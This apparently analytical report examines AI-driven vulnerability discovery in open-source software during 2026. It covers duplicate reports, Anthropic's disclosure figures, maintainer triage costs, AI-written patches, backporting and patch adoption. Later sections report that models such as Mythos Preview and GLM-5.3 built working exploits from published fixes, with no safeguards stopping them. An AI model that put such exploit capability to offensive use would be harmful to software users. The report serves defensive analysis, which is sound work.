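The clearest reports of change come from Linux. Willy Tarreau, quoted in Willison (2026), wrote in spring that the kernel's security list was receiving 5 to 10 reports a day, most of them correct, up from 2 or 3 a week about two years earlier. Every day the team also saw two people report the same bug, which Tarreau said "never happened before". In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Greg KH (2026), who maintains the kernel's stable versions, reported duplicates from different groups within the few days it takes to get a fix accepted. Clemens Lang had just described the same thing happening to other software during embargoes.

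In May Torvalds complained of "enormous duplication" from people using the same tools, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026). New kernel documentation says that several researchers often find the same bug with AI on the same day. It also says that most reports to the security team describe ordinary bugs, not vulnerabilities, so the overlap among real vulnerabilities could be quite different.

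None of these maintainers published a rate. The best available figure for the kernel comes from OpenAI's November search, in which about a third of the 948 flaws were already under public discussion. Others may have known about more of them privately, so the true overlap could be higher. Still, many people had been searching the same code all year with strong models, and OpenAI's search apparently found about 600 flaws that nobody had discussed in public.

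Anthropic's ledger gives a second figure. VulnCheck counted 1,654 duplicates among its 37,966 findings in November, or 4.4%, up from 2 duplicates in September, although a table in the same article has 1,670. But the 4.4% may use the wrong denominator. An earlier VulnCheck article, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), broke the September ledger down into fixed, withdrawn, duplicate, reported and not-yet-reported findings. These add up to 2,736, exactly the number of findings that were public at the time. If only public entries have a status, the November duplicates should be compared with the 7,349 public entries, which gives a duplicate rate of about 23%.

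That figure could be too high. Once someone else has published a flaw, Anthropic has less reason to keep its own entry secret, so duplicates may become public sooner than other findings. The jump since September does not show that overlap suddenly rose, because Anthropic had updated the ledger only in occasional large batches. The entries also do not show how many duplicates were discovered independently.

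Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them, or 0.7% of the entries then public. Some may be rediscoveries. Developers may have removed others unknowingly while changing the code for another reason. Garrity expects more such cases, since Anthropic had reported less than 10% of its findings and others keep searching the same projects.

### Why duplicate counts can mislead

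The share of reports that are duplicates can be much higher than the share of flaws found more than once. Suppose a project has received 40 reports, 11 on each of two flaws and one on each of 18 others. Half of the reports are redundant, since there are only 20 distinct flaws, but only 10% of the flaws were found more than once. Torvalds could therefore be right about enormous duplication even if most flaws had a single finder.

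Counts of either kind leave out many rediscoveries. Attackers don't report what they find. A researcher who sees that a fix is already public usually has no reason to report the flaw, and a maintainer may delete a second report without recording it. A study that ends when the fix comes out also misses everyone who would have found the flaw a month later.

Other factors also inflate counts of duplicate discoveries. Maintainers may merge two related flaws into one entry and credit both finders. News of a flaw can send many people to the same file, so the second discovery is not independent of the first. A new model's release has a similar effect, because thousands of people try it on the same famous programs in the same week. They may find the same easy flaws at first and different ones later.

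The evidence from 2026 fits the uneven case in the table better than either extreme. Searchers with similar tools keep finding the same flaws within days of each other, but large new searches still turn up hundreds that nobody had reported, and some flaws survive several audits. Best shot therefore describes the easy flaws fairly well, because a second run of the same model adds little. Total effort fits the hard flaws better, and there a searcher with a different model, method or knowledge of the code adds more than another copy of the best searcher.

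### What overlap means for attackers

Some searching is redundant when defenders find the same flaws as one another, but each fix is more valuable when attackers tend to find those flaws too. Suppose maintainers repair every flaw the ten searchers in the earlier example found, and an eleventh searcher, otherwise just like them, is an attacker. The table shows how many unrepaired flaws the attacker finds.

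| The searchers' findings | Flaws repaired | Unrepaired flaws the attacker finds |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 10 | 0 |
| Ten easy flaws, 90 hard ones | 46 | 2.7 |
| Independent, all flaws equally hard | 65 | 3.5 |

The ten searches produce the fewest repairs when their findings are identical, but they leave the attacker with nothing to find. They produce the most repairs when the findings are independent, although the attacker still finds 3.5 flaws on average and has a 97% chance of finding at least one. The last column also shows what an eleventh defender would have added, because any flaw that is new to another defender would be just as new to an attacker with the same tools.

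Even so, more searching eventually helps. In the independent case, the attacker is more likely than not to find nothing once there are 26 defenders. The uneven case requires 37, because the hard flaws run out more slowly. Both figures depend on the assumption that maintainers can repair everything the searchers find.

Users are best off when defenders search in different ways but together find every flaw that attackers find. This is a reason for at least one defender to run each tool that attackers are likely to have, including models that anyone can download, and for the others to try something different. If attackers specialise in flaws that public researchers ignore, as private groups may have done in the RAND data, defenders could find mostly the same flaws as one another and still miss the ones attackers find.

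The value of reporting a flaw also depends on who would otherwise have found it. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of Chromium and Firefox, ties that value to the chance that attackers would exploit the flaw before another well-meaning searcher reported it. A report is worth little if ten other defenders would have sent it the next day, but it could prevent a great deal of damage if an attacker would have found the flaw next.

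High overlap also weakens the case for long embargoes. In Rescorla's inequality, the argument for staying silent fails as *p<sub>r</sub>* approaches 1, because the public attacks will happen anyway and secret ones will happen first. In the exchange that Greg KH joined, Jacob Bachmeyer advised treating any flaw found with a language model as already public. That is sensible for flaws that a simple request to a common model reveals, but if a flaw took a thousand runs and a specially built harness to find, treating it as public may give attackers details they would not otherwise have had for months.

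### Whether searchers can run out of flaws

The security researcher Dan Geer asked whether flaws in software are sparse or dense. Each repair makes a noticeable difference if they are sparse, but if they are dense, one more repair is, in Geer's words, "essentially irrelevant to security". In 2026 Firefox's technology chief took the optimistic view that defects are finite. *Vulnerability Abundance* (Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos, 2026) offers a formal proof that they are infinite.

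The proof uses the Vulnerability Factory, a 622-line program written for the purpose. It starts with 11 functions, each containing one well-known kind of flaw. Each run writes and compiles a new module with five more flaws, such as a text buffer that is too short. The modules differ in details such as buffer size, and a developer can repair each one without touching the rest, so by the usual counting rules every flaw could receive its own CVE number. After *k* runs there are 11 + 5*k* flaws, and *k* has no upper limit.

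Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos anticipate the complaint that they just built a machine for making flaws. They reply that a proof of existence doesn't depend on where the flaws came from. That is fair, but they are wrong to say that their result also resolves the debate over whether flaws are dense or sparse. Their machine never runs out of flaws because it keeps adding code. Any one version of Firefox has a fixed amount of code, and therefore a finite number of places that a developer could separately repair. The proof doesn't show whether that number is 500 or 500,000, or how quickly a search would reduce it, and Geer's question is about those quantities.

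The paper is more useful on the difference between flaws and attacks. It cites estimates that attackers only ever exploit about 3% to 6% of published flaws. Defenders might therefore achieve a lot without finding every flaw, if they could predict which ones attackers will use.

Evidence about real programs is more encouraging than Rescorla's. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter traced flaws in OpenBSD over seven and a half years and fifteen versions. They separated the original code from code that developers added later, so that new mistakes could not hide progress on old ones. Of the reported flaws, 62% were in the original code, and the rate at which people reported those flaws fell significantly. In the code added or changed with each version, they counted at most one reported flaw per 30,000 lines. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues,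 extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine of Firefox. Both programs became less vulnerable with time, although newer developers did not necessarily write safer code.

These studies could count only the flaws that searchers could find at the time. In 2026 Mythos Preview found dozens more in OpenBSD, and Mozilla fixed more security bugs in one month than it had in all of 2025. Reports may fall because a program is running out of flaws, or only because people have found most of what their current methods can reveal. New methods can raise the number sharply. Linux developers fixed about 500 CVEs per kernel release for several years, but by autumn 2026 the number was close to 2,000, according to TechSpot.

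The rise proves that earlier searchers had missed many flaws, but it doesn't prove that the supply is endless. A better test would be to search one unchanged version of a program repeatedly with the same model and budget. If the sixth search found far fewer new flaws than the first, the model would be close to the limit of what it could find. Searching the same version with the next model would then show how many flaws the first model could not find.

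## Whether repair can keep up with discovery

Finding more flaws helps users only if someone fixes them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 suspected flaws to open-source maintainers and knew of patches for 629 of them. Timing and counting rules explain part of the gap. Much of the rest comes from a shortage of people who can check reports, approve changes and publish releases.

### From report to release

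Anthropic's findings reach maintainers by two routes. On the first, an outside security firm reproduces the suspected flaw, reassesses its severity, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report. On the second, Anthropic sends findings straight to the maintainers without this review, sometimes because the maintainers asked for everything at once. According to Anthropic's dashboard (2026), 1,862 of the 5,087 reports took the first route and 3,225 took the second.

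The maintainer then has to do much of the checking again. Pesoli and colleagues list the steps: tracing unfamiliar code, deciding whether an attacker can control the input, working out which versions and settings have the flaw, and reproducing the problem or ruling it out. Stenberg, who leads curl, writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that this takes the project hours to days per report, and that good reports take longer than bad ones, presumably because nobody can dismiss them at a glance. The reports rarely include a fix, but the team can usually write one quickly once it has confirmed the flaw.

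After that, somebody has to review the change, check that it breaks nothing else, publish a release and tell downstream users. In May, Anthropic put the average time to patch a high or critical flaw at two weeks. The typical wait is likely to be longer, because that average probably covers only flaws already patched, and most were still waiting for a patch.

### Anthropic's record from May to November

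Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the first figures and noted that "disclosed" on the dashboard means reported to maintainers, not made public. The table compares those figures with November's.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates, before any checking | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
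| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported, no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of reports without a known patch tripled, even though the patched share doubled. Between the two dates, the totals grew by about 21 reports and 3 patches a day. Anthropic sent more reports than these figures show; *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that it removed duplicates and some withdrawn findings from the November totals.

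A low percentage of patched flaws can mean that most reports are recent. Suppose maintainers patch every flaw three months after they hear of it. If a finder sends 100 reports a month, the maintainers will have patched half of them after six months. If the finder instead starts with 10 reports and doubles the number every month, the maintainers will have patched only 70 of 630, or 11%, although each repair still takes three months.

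Timing can't fully explain the low patch rate, though. By November all 1,596 May reports were more than five months old, well past Anthropic's 90-day deadline for publishing details. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those reports, maintainers would have patched only 39% of them. The share of real flaws patched could be somewhat higher, since some of the 1,596 have probably turned out to be duplicates or behaviour that the maintainers don't intend to change. Anthropic also misses some patches, because when a project fixes a flaw without publishing an advisory, Anthropic has to use Claude to find the change.

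Maintainers seem to repair serious flaws first. In May they had patched 75 of an estimated 530 high or critical flaws (14%), but only 22 of the other 1,066 (2%). They had therefore removed a larger share of the danger than of the flaws.

Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 had been reported to maintainers. Some of the others duplicate known problems, and Anthropic attributes many of the rest to limited capacity. Several maintainers had also asked Anthropic in May to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. A model that is better at finding vulnerabilities would only add to this backlog.

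### Counting 629 patches or 217

VulnCheck counted just 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger in November, while the dashboard's total is 629. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) breaks down the ledger's 7,349 public entries into 217 fixed, 4,866 reported but not marked as fixed, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn.

The two totals probably differ because of the embargo. The dashboard counts a patch once Anthropic knows that the maintainers have released it. The ledger reveals a finding's project and details only after the disclosure window closes, which under the 2026 rules is about 45 days after a patch. A recent patch can therefore be among the 629 while its ledger entry still has the status "disclosed". Earlier counts differed too. In June VulnCheck found 27 fixed entries when the latest dashboard total was 97,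 and in September Garrity found 202 against a dashboard total of 421.

But the embargo doesn't explain the whole gap. By November, 55 days had passed since Garrity compared the totals, so a 45-day wait should have ended for all 421 patches on the dashboard at the time of the comparison. The ledger still listed only 217. Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches and may be behind, or it may have extended the wait for some flaws. The dashboard total is probably closer to the number of repairs, but outsiders can check only the ledger's.

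VulnCheck's headline comparison, 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings, is misleading because many of the findings are candidates that nobody has reported to the maintainers, who therefore can't fix them.

In Anthropic's ledger, a duplicate is the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. The 1,654 duplicates therefore show how often its search repeats itself. VulnCheck also reads them as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws first, but neither 4.4% of all findings nor 23% of the public ones measures how often independent searchers find the same bugs.

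### What maintainers receive

Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that before AI agents, a popular open-source project had two or three bug reports a week to review and a less popular one about one a month. By March 2026 some projects were getting hundreds at once. Robinson added that many senders no longer know enough to answer maintainers' questions about the flaws they report. The maintainers then have to work out the answers themselves.

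The problem at curl changed during the year. Early AI reports were often nonsense. Stenberg showed one that described a crash in a function that doesn't exist. Curl stopped paying for reports in February. The reports that followed were mostly competent, and many described real bugs, but they were often wrong about whether a bug was a security problem.

The reports that Anthropic sent to curl give some idea of how much work it takes to assess such reports. Anthropic sent 45, of which curl has published 34. The maintainers rejected 19 of those 34, confirmed 6 as low-severity vulnerabilities and have yet to assess the other 9, so they confirmed 24% of the 25 they decided. If each decision took four hours, an assumed figure near the bottom of Stenberg's range, the team spent almost 17 hours for each confirmed vulnerability before anyone wrote a fix. Some of the 19 rejected reports may still describe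 ordinary bugs worth repairing. Curl is also among the most thoroughly audited programs in the world, so a scan of a neglected project would probably find more serious flaws for the same effort.

Anthropic's own reviewing has fallen behind too. By October it had found over 29,000 candidates and reviewed about 6,000. It responded by offering projects free, periodic scans on request, as Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes. Poireault notes that maintainers who sign up triage the findings themselves. This is a good offer for a project with spare hours, since it gets findings that would otherwise wait for a security firm, but if the maintainers have no spare time, the findings will wait with them instead of with Anthropic.

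GitHub and Microsoft tried the opposite approach with MDASH, a tool Microsoft introduced in May in *Defense at AI speed* (2026). Their pilot reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects, or about 16 per project (Wolf and Cochran, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, 2026). If "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than one finding in twenty reached a maintainer. At four hours per report, maintainers would need about 400 hours to assess 99 reports and 8,000 hours to assess 2,000.

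Outsiders can remove false alarms in this way, but they are worse at judging how much a flaw matters to a particular project. Anthropic's outside firms gave the same severity rating as Claude in 88% of 1,868 cases. Maintainers disagreed with Claude far more often. Garrity found that, among the findings both had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers apply their own project's rules and know which parts of the code an attacker can realistically reach, so they still have to make the final triage decision, even after someone else has done most of the work.

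### What an accepted fix costs

Pesoli and colleagues express this problem as a sum of five costs:

*C*<sub>total</sub> = *C<sub>G</sub>* + *C<sub>V</sub>* + *C<sub>I</sub>* + *C<sub>R</sub>* + *C<sub>T</sub>*

*C<sub>G</sub>* is the cost of generating candidates, *C<sub>V</sub>* of validating them, *C<sub>I</sub>* of proving their impact where necessary, *C<sub>R</sub>* of preparing patches and tests, and *C<sub>T</sub>* of the maintainers' triage, review and release. The formula for the cost per accepted fix leaves out *C<sub>I</sub>* and divides the sum of the other four by the number of candidates that turn out to be real vulnerabilities.

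Validation costs money for every candidate, but the last two costs arise only for real flaws. With one hourly wage *w* for everybody, the cost per accepted fix therefore becomes

(*g* + *h<sub>v</sub>w*) / *π* + (*h<sub>r</sub>* + *h<sub>t</sub>*)*w*

where *g* is the cost of generating one candidate, *π* is the share of candidates that are real, and *h<sub>v</sub>*, *h<sub>r</sub>* and *h<sub>t</sub>* are the hours for validation, preparing the fix, and the maintainers' review and release. Cheaper searching reduces *g*. If it also reduces *π*, people have to check more candidates for every real flaw, and the total can rise.

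The next table uses invented numbers to compare two searches. An hour of work costs $150, and checking a candidate takes one hour. Preparing a fix takes four hours, and reviewing and releasing it takes two.

| Per accepted fix | Careful search | Cheap search |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one candidate | $400 | $10 |
| Share of candidates that are real | 50% | 5% |
| Candidates needed | 2 | 20 |
| Generating them | $800 | $200 |
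| Checking them | $300 | $3,000 |
| Preparing, reviewing and releasing the fix | $900 | $900 |
| **Total** | **$2,000** | **$4,100** |
| Hours of work | 8 | 26 |

The cheap search produces candidates at a fortieth of the cost of the more expensive search, but spends twice as much per accepted fix. It would save money only if at least 15% of its candidates were real.

Maintainers' hours may matter more than dollars, because many projects can't buy more of them. If the maintainers have 80 hours a month and do all the work after discovery, they can complete 10 fixes from the careful search or 3 from the cheap one. If the finder checks the candidates and prepares the fixes, the maintainers need only two hours for each and can complete 40. Pesoli and colleagues recommend this division of labor, with companies that scan open-source code paying for validation and patches as well as the search. They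 propose judging such work by the number of accepted fixes per maintainer-hour.

Stenberg quotes an example from Contrast Security, which sells tools for protecting applications. An AI scan of a program with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them all at half an hour each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

The comparison changes if software can do the checking. If an automatic test leaves a person only six minutes of work per candidate, or $15, the cheap search costs $1,400 per fix and the careful one $1,730. Mozilla's requirement that each copy of the model produce a working test case is this kind of check, and it helps explain why Mozilla could handle so many findings. Such tests work well for flaws that crash a program. A flaw that lets the wrong user open a file may not crash anything, so checking it can require a person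 who knows who was supposed to have access.

### Fixes written by AI

AI may also be able to write the fixes. The most favourable evidence comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition in which DARPA, the US defence research agency, had autonomous systems find and patch flaws. *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), by the winners, Team Atlanta, describes a test of ten combinations of AI models and coding tools on 63 crashes from the final, all caused by artificial flaws in real open-source projects. Each agent received the code, an input that triggered the crash and the crash log. It had up to three attempts, with error messages in between. The researchers then reviewed all 630 patches by hand.

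In 2025 an earlier agent correctly repaired 33 of the 63 flaws (52%). By February 2026 the best combinations repaired about 45 (71%) and the weakest about 36 (57%). However, 20% to 40% of the patches that passed every automatic check were wrong. Most often they changed something the program was supposed to do. Others stopped the crash without removing its cause, for example by enlarging a buffer instead of correcting the faulty size calculation. In a flaw modelled on Log4j's, many agents restricted the dangerous lookups to certain protocols instead of disabling them.

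1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), known as the FLAWED study, found much lower success rates. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 write 6,480 patches for six serious flaws in programs such as Linux, Chrome and the mail server Exim. They excluded 400 patches because the model appeared to have looked up the official fix. Of the rest, 26.0% repaired the flaw cleanly, 20.1% repaired it but changed unrelated behaviour, and 53.9% left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both. The researchers had expected a success rate above 67%.

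Correct information about the flaw and how to fix it helped only a little. With it, 31% of patches were clean, compared with 15% when the information was wrong. More than a third of the patches that repaired the flaw were fragile, because they blocked a known route to the dangerous code but left the code in place, so an attacker might reach it another way.

The studies differ mainly in the flaws they used. Team Atlanta wanted a broad range of flaws rather than especially hard ones. 1Password chose only flaws whose fixes involve several files, functions or paths through the code. The flaws also had to be less than two months old, so that the models could not have memorised the answers, according to co-author Keith Hoodlet in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026). Six flaws are a small sample, and results varied widely between them. 1Password also acknowledges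 criticism that its cost limits and default settings may have held the models back. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026, which probably do better, given how much the agents improved in the year before Team Atlanta's test.

Ordinary bug fixes have a similar problem. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers reviewed AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark based on real problems in open-source projects, and would have rejected many of them. The tests seldom rejected valid patches. Maintainers also reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one of those problems.

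Writing a patch is already cheap. 1Password paid $2 to $3 per attempt, including automatic validation, or roughly $8 to $11 per clean fix. Most of the effort goes into finding out which patch is clean. At a 26% success rate, a reviewer reads almost four patches to find a good one. If each takes an hour to judge, the review takes nearly as long as the four hours needed to write the fix by hand in the invented example. At an 80% success rate, the reviewer needs only an hour and a quarter, so AI saves most of the time.

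Reviewers can also compare patches. When Team Atlanta had one agent choose among patches from several others, this approach did at least as well as the best single agent, and three candidates were generally enough. Anthropic advised 1Password to test patches by running them as well as reading them, and to keep experts as the final reviewers for now.

Companies that own their code can already use AI fixes on a large scale. In May, Anthropic reported that customers had used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. By then, it knew of only 97 patches from its entire open-source scan. Anthropic attributes much of this difference to ownership, since a company can change its own code without relying on volunteers or coordinated disclosure. The comparison isn't exact, because companies choose what to scan and nobody outside them has checked the 2,100 repairs. Still, it suggests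 that writing patches is not the main obstacle to open-source repair.

### Within a project and across projects

Within one project, triage and patch-writing follow the total-effort rule fairly closely. When GitHub's staff spend an hour rejecting a false report, a maintainer has that hour for other work. Two volunteers can work on two flaws at the same time, and an AI agent can draft a repair for a third.

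Approving fixes is harder to share than preparing them. Suppose helpers prepare 40 good fixes a month, but only one person can approve releases, and that person has 20 hours a month and needs two hours per fix. The project can release only 10 fixes a month, however many helpers it has. A second approver with the same hours would double that, but a project can't hand out approval authority quickly, because a useful helper may turn out to be an attacker, as happened at XZ Utils.

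Total effort is a poor description of repair across projects, because a maintainer of one project usually can't repair another. For example, a product might have ten components, each maintained by a separate project that receives 10 reports of serious flaws a month. Nine of the projects can each fix 20 a month, and the tenth can fix 2. Their combined capacity is 182 fixes a month for 100 reports, but the tenth project still falls 8 further behind every month, and extra capacity at the other nine doesn't help the product's users.

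The weakest-link model fits better here, with two qualifications. A company can patch its own copy of the tenth component without waiting for the project, which makes this a weaker-link case in Arce and Sandler's sense. People who triage reports can also move between projects more easily than maintainers can, as they did in the GitHub pilot, which is the idea behind shared repair teams. How much the slowest project harms users depends on whether unpatched flaws are concentrated in a few projects or spread across many, which Anthropic's totals don't show.

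Slow projects will soon have less time to repair flaws before the details become public. For flaws reported from January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* replaces the 90-day deadline with 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for the rest. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for 14 more days. Even with that extension, if a project takes 90 days to repair a serious flaw, attackers could have the details for 46 days before there is a patch. Anthropic says it may make exceptions and will try to agree on a manageable pace before sending one project a large number of findings. A slower pace reduces the maintainers' workload, but the flaws Anthropic holds back stay in the code, where somebody else may find them.

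## Whether fixes reach the people who run the software

A finished repair still has to pass through several hands before it reaches running machines, and attackers can often read it before then.

### From the main branch to a running machine

Most projects develop new code on a main branch and keep separate release branches for the versions people already use. A maintainer who fixes a flaw on the main branch has to copy the fix to each supported release branch, which developers call backporting, and then publish new versions. Linux distributions such as Debian, which package thousands of components, build and test their own copies, as do companies whose products contain the component. Finally, somebody has to install the update and restart the program, because a running program keeps using the old code.

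| Hand-over | Who has to act | What can stop the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Backport | Maintainers | They forget, or the old code differs too much |
| Release | Maintainers | The fix sits in public code without a new version, as Brotli's did for eight months |
| Package | Distributions | Nobody tells them that the change concerns security |
| Build into products | Vendors | They don't know they have a copy |
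| Install and restart | Whoever runs the software | They fear breaking something, or have no time |

If each of the five steps lets 90% of fixes through in time, only 59% reach a running machine. Sistany argues that backporting, release scheduling and customers' upgrade cycles are among the expensive parts of a repair, and that using AI to write the patch doesn't make them cheaper. Sistany knows of no published cost breakdown that would test this.

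Delays in assigning CVE numbers can slow the spread of a fix. In an August 2026 comment quoted in Willison (2026), Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the cloud storage copying program rclone, wrote that getting a CVE number now takes three to four weeks instead of two or three days. Rclone therefore publishes fixes with "CVE-PENDING" in the release notes. Companies whose scanners look up CVE numbers may not learn for weeks that they need the new version.

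### Fixes that never leave the main branch

In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, Bressers (2026) interviews Nisimi, a researcher at the security company Orca who looks for security fixes that were never carried over to released versions. Nisimi found well-known projects whose maintainers had fixed a serious flaw on the main branch but not in the latest release. The maintainers usually knew it was a security problem, since the commit often cited a security advisory number, and anyone could read the commit. Much of the backporting is manual because only the maintainers know which versions they still support. Small teams tend to neglect it in favour of new features, and some have set up automatic backporting that they never use. Nisimi's scans have produced thousands of results, but without a count of the fixes that maintainers did backport, we can't calculate how often they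 fail to.

*Missing Security-Fix Backporting for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies security fixes to workflows, the files that tell GitHub how to test, build and publish a program. A weakness in a workflow can let an attacker tamper with what the project ships. The researchers found 69,865 security fixes to workflows in 24,238 projects, then used an automatic scanner to check whether each fix had reached the project's release branches. Of 474,490 branches, 47.3% still had the weakness, 16.6% no longer had it, and the rest did not contain the file, so 74% of the branches with the file were still vulnerable. Only 19,476 branches appeared to have received a deliberate backport, with a median delay of 243 days.

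Abandoned branches don't explain the result. In a sample of 600, the rate was 46.5% among branches updated in the previous six months. However, all the vulnerable branches belonged to 30% of the projects, which had about 31 each. Workflows also aren't the code that users run. Many of the weaknesses are risky habits, such as referring to an outside component by a label that its owner can move. Maintainers may take more care to backport a fix for a flaw that lets an attacker into the product itself.

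AI could help at this step because somebody has already designed the fix. A tool by Ma and colleagues produced a backport that passed the scanner's checks for 67.9% of 12,000 vulnerable files. They sent 176 of these to projects, whose developers confirmed or fixed 44. Lbath and colleagues report that Linux maintainers accepted every backport that another AI agent submitted.

### How many fixes operators install

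The best recent data on whether organisations install fixes come from Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which draws on more than a billion records of detected flaws. Sistany summarises its figures for the flaws in CISA's catalogue, which lists flaws that attackers have already used. Organisations had fully fixed 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and had not touched 16%, up from 12%. They had fixed the remaining 58% on some machines but not all. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days.

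A heavier workload, rather than less effort, seems to be why teams fixed a smaller share of these flaws. Qualys, a security company that contributed data, counted 527.3 million instances, up from 295.8 million. The median time to close an instance stayed at nine days, but that figure covers only instances that teams closed. If Verizon's percentages also hold for instances, teams fixed about 137 million in 2025, up from 112 million the year before, but left more unfixed.

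These figures describe the organisations that run software and don't show how quickly maintainers produced the fixes. They also don't separate open-source components from products such as Windows. They cover only flaws that attackers were already using, which organisations have the strongest reason to fix, so other flaws probably go unfixed for longer. Because the figures predate the large AI searches of 2026, AI discovery didn't cause the decline, but it is adding updates to a backlog that was already growing.

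Operators often know that a fix exists and decide to wait. In a Linux Foundation survey of 308 people who work on security, the most common reason for postponing a fix was the risk of breaking something (28%), followed by lack of time (22%). OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) adds that 83% worried about the work of handling a high volume of updates, while 44% felt prepared for it. The person who wrote the article runs ActiveState, one of the survey's sponsors.

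Old copies of vulnerable software can stay in use for years. Orca Security's *2026 state of application security report* (2026) found that 77% of organisations had serious flaws in containers, which are programs packaged with their components, for more than 90 days. Half still had a dependency affected by Log4Shell. The data came from 1,079 organisations (Williams, 2026, *Orca Security flags AI secrets & supply chain gaps*). An organisation counts even if it has a single old copy, so the percentages make the average machine look more exposed than it is, although an attacker may need only one old copy.

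### What a published fix tells attackers

A fix shows where the flaw was, so anyone who compares the old version with the new one has far less code to examine than the person who found the flaw. Turning that knowledge into a working attack used to take scarce experts a long time. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's fix, and they cite a 2020 Mandiant analysis in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 published flaws.

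Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic gave the company's models 18 fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs programs on web pages. Mythos Preview produced its first working attack in under an hour and eight in about 12 hours. Mozilla released these fixes to users a median of 19 days after making them public. The test used the engine alone, so an attacker would still have had to get past the browser's other protections. The model also built attacks from fixes to Windows, whose source code is closed. From 21 fixes, it built eight attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at about $2,000 each. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for companies, typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of devices and forces a restart only on day 11.

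Mythos Preview was a restricted model, but the research group Epoch AI got similar results with GLM-5.3, which anyone can download. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the model only what was public when each Firefox version came out. For all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, it built a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded, using about $1,000 of computing each. No provider's safeguards stopped it. The model had up to 48 hours per attempt, and its fastest success took 12. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) reports that the model identified which changes concerned security, even though Mozilla had published the fixes as ordinary improvements without details of the flaws.

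The $1,000 excludes preparation. Epoch spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work and a similar sum on Chrome without success, although Ament and colleagues warn that this failure is weak evidence of Chrome's safety. Attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also required a second, unpublished flaw, which the model found by itself in every attempt, according to KIberblick. With a shorter patch gap, the first flaw would not have been available for those attacks, and Mozilla fixed the second on 27 October.

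Real attacks haven't visibly sped up yet. Lbath and colleagues looked at flaws that CISA added to its catalogue within 90 days of the CVE record. In every year since 2022, the median delay between record and listing was two to five days, and 24% to 30% of these flaws were listed on or before the day of the record. But the 2026 data cover records only up to mid-July, before GLM-5.3 was released, so they can't show what happened once any attacker could download such a model.

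### Embargoes that leak through the fix

When an embargoed flaw affects several vendors' products, the vendors have to release their fixes together. Jericho (2026), in *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead*, explains that if one vendor releases its fix first, outsiders can examine it and work out that the others' products have the same flaw.

Open-source projects find it harder to keep flaws secret because they normally discuss changes in public. In May 2026 a Linux developer followed the usual practice for networking code by telling a closed group about a serious flaw and fixing it in public without drawing attention to it. Someone outside the group noticed the change, recognized the flaw and disclosed it publicly, which ended the embargo.

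Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the compiler for the OCaml programming language, argues that even a hint about a flaw can now be enough to find it. According to Willison, Madhavapeddy's website received probes for a particular kind of flaw about ten minutes after developers shared a patch for it. Releasing the fix within a week or two would normally have been reasonable. The timing suggests a link, but automated scanners try common attacks on websites all day, so the probes may have been unrelated to the patch. Madhavapeddy's own experiment is better evidence. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes his account of using AI agents to find the flaw from only a rough idea of what it was about. Madhavapeddy recommends faster patching and release, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026).

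An embargo can also fail because it lasts too long. Wiz Research used AI models to find a flaw in PHP, the language used by WordPress and many websites, and reported it on 24 August. According to the timeline Willison reproduces, PHP's maintainers acknowledged the report four weeks later and released the fix on 21 October, 58 days after the report. By then, according to Lbath and colleagues, three parties had reported the same flaw and somebody had tried to exploit it. Whoever tried may have found the flaw independently or learned of it from a leak.

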